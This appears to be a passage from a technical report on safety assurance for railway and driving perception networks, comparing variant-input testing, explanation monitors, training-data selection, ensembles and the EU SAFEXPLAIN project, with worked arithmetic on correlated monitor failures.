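Which errors MarMot's relations can detect depends on how the steering errors on the original and the variant combine. Let e₁ be the error on the original and e₂ the error on the variant, both in degrees to the right. The discrepancy is |e₁ − e₂| for the four relations that require the steering to stay the same, and |e₁ + e₂| for the mirror relation.

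A network that always pulls two degrees to the right makes the same error on both images, so the discrepancy is 0 under the darkening relation and 4 under the mirror relation. A network that steers too weakly in every bend might give +1.0 where +6.0 is correct and −1.0 on the mirror image. Both outputs are wrong by five degrees, but the mirror discrepancy is 0. A network that always steered straight ahead would satisfy all five relations.

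Combining relations therefore helps with some errors, but both runs still use the same learned weights. Even separately trained networks tend to fail together. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) found it hard to get the correlation between their errors below 0.5, even with separate training data and different designs. If two detectors each miss a share p of people and their misses have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is

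p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two detectors each miss 1% of people (p = 1%) and their misses are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), both miss the same person in one case in 10,000. With ρ = 0.5, both miss about one person in 200, so the second detector only halves the misses. The correlation would probably be even higher between two runs of a single network.

Somebody may also deliberately alter an image to fool a network, which is called an adversarial attack. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists a 2025 paper by the Barcelona team on using image changes to counter such attacks. Attackers can respond by designing images that fool the network even after those changes.

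### Scenes without a valid variant

An alarm means little if the altered image shows something the component was never meant to handle. Mirroring works for a lane-following vehicle with its camera in the middle, but Ayerdi and colleagues note that it fails for overtaking, which drivers can usually do on only one side. It would also fail for the railway signs described earlier, because it turns the shapes on an Sh1 sign from 45 degrees to 135 degrees, which matches none of the three signs.

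Lighting can also affect whether a change is valid. Suppose that at dusk a person has a pixel value of 70 against a background of 50. Subtracting 77 turns both black and erases the person, so the darkening check would compare a dim but usable image with a useless one. The train could switch the check off whenever the image was too dark, but then the check would be unavailable when people are hardest to see.

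Distance causes a similar problem. In the earlier camera example, a person is about nine pixels tall at 390 metres, which is roughly the train's stopping distance. MarMot's blur averages five neighbouring pixels, which would blend most of the figure into the background. Engineers would have to check each image change at the distances where an alarm can still help.

Some components also store information from earlier images. A tracker that received the original and mirrored images in turn would record a person as jumping from one side of the line to the other. To prevent this, Ayerdi and colleagues keep two memories, one for the originals and one for the variants, and load the right one before each run. The memories may gradually diverge, so a disagreement now could result from something that happened several seconds ago.

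### Measurements that would justify relying on the monitor

A railway could begin with an inexpensive test on recordings. In the trial proposed earlier, in which detectors run on trains with human drivers, engineers would collect the images in which the detector missed a person near the track, then run the detector on altered copies. If it also missed 80 out of 100 such people in the mirrored copies, the mirror relation could catch at most about 20% of dangerous misses, whatever the threshold. The railway could then drop that relation before building anything.

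The engineers should count people instead of images, because an image may otherwise count as a success when the system detects five track workers but misses a child. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes such measures for systems that combine several detectors, though it leaves choosing the best combination of images and detectors to future work.

If a relation passed this test, the railway would measure how often it raised false alarms over whole seasons, including days with harmless rain or low sun. The rover's rate of 13 false alarms an hour would be intolerable on a passenger train. As in the trial proposed for explanation monitors, only alarms that left the train enough room to stop would count. Smoothing reduces that room, since a train at 100 kilometres an hour travels 28 metres while the monitor waits one second for more images. A monitor that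 did well could go on to the same braking tests on a closed track.

They should also compare the monitor with other uses of the same computing power. A computer that can run the detector twice could instead run a larger detector once, or process images from a second, infrared camera. Either might find people whom the smaller detector misses in both copies of the original image.

Good evidence is much easier to collect for hardware faults, because engineers can inject thousands of them into the chip's calculations in a laboratory. If the comparison caught all of 3,000 dangerous faults drawn at random from those expected in service, it would probably miss at most one in a thousand such faults.

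## Do the three methods together give more assurance than each alone?

The three methods together cover more kinds of fault than any one alone, because each has gaps that another can partly fill. But they tend to fail on the same people, so multiplying their individual failure rates would overstate the gain.

### Six sources of hazard

The table shows what each method can do about six sources of hazard. A consistent error is one that the detector makes on an image and on every altered copy of it.

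| Source of hazard | Training data selection | Explanation monitoring | Variant-input comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing conditions | Prevents, if somebody listed the condition | May detect | May detect, if an alteration imitates the condition |
| Wrong labels | Prevents, if label checks cover difficult images | May detect, when engineers review errors | Cannot see labels, but may detect unstable outputs they cause |
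| Spurious cues | Prevents, if somebody suspected the cue | May detect in reviews, rarely in operation | May detect, if an alteration removes the cue |
| Unstable outputs | Prevents some, through training on altered copies | May detect | May detect, for the alterations tested |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Cannot see conditions that arise after release | May detect | May detect |
| Consistent error | Prevents, if somebody knows of it | Cannot see, if the explanation looks normal | Cannot see, if the output should stay the same |

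The methods complement each other best on unfamiliar inputs. For example, if smoke from a trackside fire drifts across the line and the training data contains no similar images, the attribution maps may still become speckled and the detector's outputs on altered copies of the image may diverge.

The three methods together do worst on consistent errors, such as always missing a child in a grey coat. Neither explanation monitoring nor variant-input comparison is likely to reveal the problem, and engineers cannot collect training data for a problem they do not know about.

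### Turning failures into training data

One method can supply what another lacks. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, built a tool called HUDD that uses explanations of errors to choose new training images:

1. HUDD runs the network on a labelled test set and keeps the images that the network gets wrong.
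2. For each of these images, it traces the output back through the network and scores how much each neuron contributed. The scores for one layer form a heatmap.
3. It calculates the distance between every two heatmaps, d(A, B) = √Σ(Aᵢⱼ − Bᵢⱼ)², and groups similar ones.
4. Engineers look at a few images from each group and try to identify a common cause.
5. From a pool of new, unlabelled images, HUDD picks those whose heatmaps are closest to the groups.
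6. Annotators label the chosen images, and the engineers retrain the network. They duplicate images from the smaller groups so that rare causes count as much as common ones.

Four of the six networks in the experiment monitor car drivers and came from work at the supplier IEE. In one group of errors, the driver's pupil was barely visible. In another, the eye looked straight ahead, a direction the engineers had not defined a label for. Some errors in judging head position occurred in images with visible white teeth, which no training image showed. Few engineers would have listed teeth in a table of operating conditions, so explanations can add conditions to the list used to select training data.

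The next table compares HUDD with the better of two simple alternatives. Both alternatives label as many new images as HUDD does but choose them at random. One retrains the network on all of them, and the other only on those the network got wrong.

| Task | Original accuracy | Best random selection | HUDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 95.95% | 95.80% | 96.23% |
| Open or closed eyes | 88.03% | 92.33% | 94.41% |
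| Head position | 44.07% | 66.73% | 68.13% |
| Facial landmarks | 44.99% | 73.83% | 75.23% |
| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 92.73% | 93.03% |
| Glasses or no glasses | 84.12% | 96.67% | 97.04% |

HUDD raised accuracy by 0.28 to 30.24 percentage points, but most of the larger gains came from more labelled images. Choosing the images by heatmap added 0.30 to 2.08 points. HUDD also needs access to the network's internal workings. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022) points out that companies often buy finished networks that they cannot modify, so they cannot use HUDD on them.

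Variant inputs that fail the comparison can also become training examples. *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (2019) describes a tool that found thousands of detection errors with artificial images, and retraining on such images substantially improved accuracy. In a student project, *Enhancing Deep Learning Model Robustness through Metamorphic Re-Training* (2024), Mostafa, Lotfy and Togru repeatedly tested and retrained models on small pictures of digits and everyday objects. The models' robustness score rose by 17 percentage points on average.

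This kind of retraining can make a consistent error worse. Mostafa and colleagues' algorithms learn partly from the network's own predictions, so not every image needs a human label. FixMatch, one of these algorithms, uses a confident prediction on a slightly altered image as the correct label for a strongly altered copy. If the train detector were confident that the track was clear when a child in a grey coat stood on it, FixMatch would train it to make the same prediction in the dark. The number of violations would fall even though the detector would miss the child more often.

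Retraining a monitor on its own errors can also improve it. Cheng and colleagues built a tool for Baidu's driving software that searches a simulator for scenes in which its collision monitor is wrong, then retrains the monitor on them. After six hours, the monitor did better on dangerous situations it had previously missed than monitors retrained on random scenes or on scenes chosen to cause collisions.

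### Why a reused test proves less

Fahmy and colleagues measured accuracy on the same test images whose errors had guided HUDD's selection of training data. The random alternatives did not use those errors, so part of HUDD's small advantage may come from tailoring the selection to those test images. Testing on new images would show how much.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that the train detector misses 10% of people. Half of these misses come from a few common causes, and the other half come from 50 rare causes, each responsible for one miss in 1,000 encounters. Engineers test the detector on 300 encounters. All the common causes turn up, but each rare cause has only a 26% chance of appearing, so about 13 of the 50 do.

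Suppose retraining then removes every cause the engineers have seen. The detector now misses nobody in the same 300 encounters. By the 3/n rule, a perfect result on 300 new encounters would support an upper limit of 1% on the miss rate. But 37 rare causes remain, so the true miss rate is 3.7%.

Metamorphic tests have the same weakness. If engineers retrain a detector on darkened images, it will probably pass the darkening test even if it has not become better at dusk. To avoid this, the engineers can reserve some recordings and at least one type of alteration for the final test. If they change the detector because of a failure in that test, they need new recordings for the next test.

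### When two monitors miss the same failures

Suppose that an explanation monitor misses 40% of the detector's dangerous failures and a variant-input monitor misses 50%. The train responds if either raises an alarm. If their misses have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]

If the two monitors' misses are independent, the pair misses 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, the pair misses 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.245, or about 32%. In the worst case, the variant-input monitor misses everything that the explanation monitor misses, and the pair misses 40%, the same as the explanation monitor alone.

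A correlation coefficient can also hide a limit on how much additional monitors could help. Suppose that 30% of failures are consistent errors that neither monitor can detect, and that they miss the other failures independently. Together they miss about 33% of all failures, almost the same as with a correlation of 0.5. However, adding a third monitor that also cannot detect consistent errors could not bring the figure below 30%.

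A second monitor also adds false alarms. Suppose each monitor raises a false alarm in 5% of normal checks. The pair then raises one in 9.75% of normal checks if the false alarms are independent, and in 10% if they never coincide. At one check a second, independent monitors would together raise about 350 false alarms an hour, compared with 180 for one monitor. The railway could require both monitors to agree before the train responds. With independent errors, this would reduce false alarms to nine an hour, but the pair would miss 70% of failures. A second monitor is therefore useful only if the pair catches more failures than the better monitor would alone at the same false-alarm rate.

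Training data selection and monitoring can overlap in a less obvious way. Suppose that in 10,000 encounters the detector misses 90 people in fog and 10 people in grey coats, and that a monitor catches 80% of the misses in fog but none of the others:

| Measures in use | Dangerous misses left |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Monitor only | 28 |
| More foggy training images only | 19 |
| Both | 11.8 |

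Multiplying the two improvements gives an expected 5.3 misses (100 × 0.28 × 0.19), less than half the true number. The new training images removed mostly the failures that the monitor was good at catching, so its catch rate fell from 72% to 38% even though nobody had changed it. Engineers therefore have to measure a monitor again after each round of retraining.

### Three monitors on a runway approach

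In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) measured such a combination on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They did not use an explanation monitor or variant inputs, but their results are a good check on the arithmetic.

One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the operational design domain. Another rejected images with unusual brightness, colour saturation, detail or number of edges. The third looked for unusual activity near the network's output. The network made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 artificial images. The percentages below are calculated from the published results.

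| Monitors | Images rejected | Errors caught | Error rate in accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 20.5% | 23% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 19.1% | 20% | 19.9% |
| Network activity | 10.6% | 20% | 18.1% |
| Conditions and activity | 27.7% | 37% | 17.6% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because together they catch nearly as many errors as the sum of their separate catches. The misses were almost independent, since 52% of errors escaped all the monitors, close to the 49% expected from multiplying the three miss rates.

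Independence alone does not make a monitor useful, however, because a monitor that rejected images at random would also miss errors independently of the others. The image-properties monitor was close to random, rejecting 19.1% of images and catching 20% of errors. Adding it to the other two monitors caught more errors only by rejecting many more images, and the accepted images were no more reliable than before.

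The image-properties monitor was more useful when the researchers damaged the images. With moderate blur, the network was wrong on 42% of images and the monitor rejected every image, which is reasonable if a camera has lost focus. With moderate artificial fog, the network was wrong on 26%, not much worse than in clear conditions, but the monitor rejected 79% of images. Dario and colleagues accept that the combined system rejects too many good images for safety-critical use.

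### One list, one dataset and one network

The three methods share weaknesses that the runway monitors partly avoided. The monitor of operating conditions used the aircraft's position and angle, which do not depend on the camera or the network. In a typical train design, engineers would use the same list of conditions to choose the training images, record normal explanations and decide which alterations to test. If nobody listed grey coats, all three methods could fail on the same child, which safety engineers call a common-cause failure.

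The methods also share training data. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (2021) notes that many recent monitors for learned components use the training data. A monitor that learned what is normal from footage of people in vests has the same gap as a detector trained on that footage. Mislabelled training images can also cause errors in both.

Explanation monitors and variant-input comparisons both use the detector's own learned weights. If the network has never learned to distinguish a grey coat from gravel, neither method has another source of information about the coat.

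These overlaps matter for certification because, according to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), IEC 61508 requires sufficient independence between a component and its monitor. Engineers have to analyse failures that the two could share and failures that could spread from one to the other. A monitor that reads the detector's explanations or reruns its weights would have difficulty meeting this requirement, and an independent checker with its own sensor is much more likely to meet it.

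Engineers can reduce some of the overlap. Different teams could write the lists of training and testing conditions. The railway could build its monitors from recordings that the detector's developers never used, and train the monitoring network separately. Each step would add cost, and even separately trained detectors often miss the same people.

### Explanations against ensembles

Other monitors may use the available computing power better. A deep ensemble consists of several networks that engineers train on the same data from different random starting points. If their outputs for an image are y₁ to y_N, with average ȳ, their disagreement is

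σ² = (1/N) Σ (yₙ − ȳ)²

A high value suggests that the image is difficult. Monte Carlo dropout approximates this value with less computation. It runs one network many times, switching off random neurons each time, and measures how much the outputs vary. Both methods resemble variant-input comparison, but they vary the network instead of the image.

Grewal and colleagues compared these monitors with ThirdEye, which uses attribution maps, and SelfOracle, which uses camera images, on the same 265 simulated driving failures. The figures are averages over warning times of one to three seconds and over the three causes of failure.

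| Monitor | Failures caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 94% | 96% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 94% | 78% |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 92% | 37% |
| ThirdEye | 88% | 24% |
| SelfOracle | 79% | 60% |

Even the small ensemble beat the explanation monitor on both measures. The driving network was tiny, though, and running five copies of a modern train detector would need far more computing power. The ensembles also consisted of newly trained networks that could all drive well, and these networks processed recordings of other networks' failures, so the experiment does not show how well an ensemble would detect weaknesses its own members share.

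Pairing ThirdEye with SelfOracle would be worth testing. In milder bad weather, ThirdEye missed 25% of failures and SelfOracle missed 16%. The pair would miss 4% if their misses were independent and 16% if ThirdEye also missed every failure that SelfOracle missed, compared with 8% for an ensemble of ten networks. The pair would also raise the false alarms of both. Grewal and colleagues expected that pairing dropout with ThirdEye or SelfOracle would not beat the ensembles, but they cited the extra computation, which does not affect how many failures a pair would catch.

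The ranking may differ on another vehicle. Ayerdi and colleagues found that, on a small rover, variant-input comparison did at least as well as ensembles and dropout.

More recently, Cheng and colleagues compared their monitor with two distance-based safety rules and an autoencoder on simulated collisions. At a junction, with thresholds set to allow about 5% false alarms, their monitor flagged 65% of the moments in the last three seconds before a collision. The better rule flagged 35% and the autoencoder 23%.

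Results for whole journeys made the monitor look better than it was. In the motorway test, it raised an alarm in all 25 journeys that ended in a collision. But only 37.3% of its alarms were correct, which implies that it also raised an alarm in 42 of the 50 safe journeys. A railway should ask for both the share of collisions detected and the share of alarms that were correct before it believes that a monitor, or a combination of monitors, catches everything.

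Combining sources of information sometimes adds nothing, as Advani and colleagues found with their path-planning monitors. They got a similar result for a network that maps the lanes around a car. A monitor that used only the finished map predicted large errors with an AUROC of 0.825, one that used the network's internal activity reached 0.780, and one that used both reached 0.811, which was statistically indistinguishable from using the map alone. When they instead combined the scores of the first two monitors and rejected the riskiest 20% of images, the error rate in the rest fell only from 32.86% to 32.78%. The errors that the internal activity predicted were mostly ones already predictable from the map.

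### SAFEXPLAIN, from demonstration to certification

The EU project SAFEXPLAIN, which ran from October 2022 to September 2025, tried to combine several of these safeguards in one design. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center coordinated the six partners, and its work on running a detector on altered copies of an image was part of the project. CORDIS's *Safe and Explainable Critical Embedded Systems Based on AI* also lists project publications on ensembles and on distinguishing deliberate attacks from ordinary sensor problems.

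According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, which covers the first 18 months, the partners defined a development process that includes the choice of training and validation data. They also developed supervisors that check during operation whether an input differs from the training data, whether the model can be trusted on inputs that resemble that data, and whether the image contains enough information. For a system trained only on people, an image of a dog would fail the first check, and an image of two overlapping people might fail the last.

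The partners designed separate architectures for AI that only provides extra information, AI that helps manage safety, and AI that performs the safety function itself. The distinction matters because a driver warning requires much weaker evidence than an automatic brake.

In July 2025 the project presented a small demonstration with replaceable modules for the AI component, its supervisors and its diagnostics. insideHPC's *BSC's SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025) describes the spacecraft version, in which AI identifies a satellite and estimates its position during docking while the platform monitors for drift and sensor faults. The AI influences the manoeuvre but does not decide it alone. The car version was meant to support assisted braking, and the rail version to help find anomalies in signalling or on-board equipment. Full demonstrators were due that September. AIKO's *safexplain outcome*, an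 account by the partner that led the space work, describes the guidelines, libraries and tools as validated in all three case studies.

The project also produced a public list of anticipated conditions, exida Development's *Scenarios catalogue and Triggering Condition* (2025), which covers cars, railways and aerospace. Other engineers can point out omissions, but if every team uses the list for data, monitors and tests, any remaining omission will affect all of them.

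The demonstrations show that these safeguards can run together on one on-board computer. They do not establish how often the AI component and its supervisors would fail together in service. According to CORDIS, the project planned reviews by its own certification experts and by an independent assessor. The project's first report also mentions a positive assessment of the development process, but that does not certify a train, because certification covers a particular system in a stated use. The project's ambition, according to CORDIS, is to produce designs that enable certification, and the demonstrators remain uncertified research systems.
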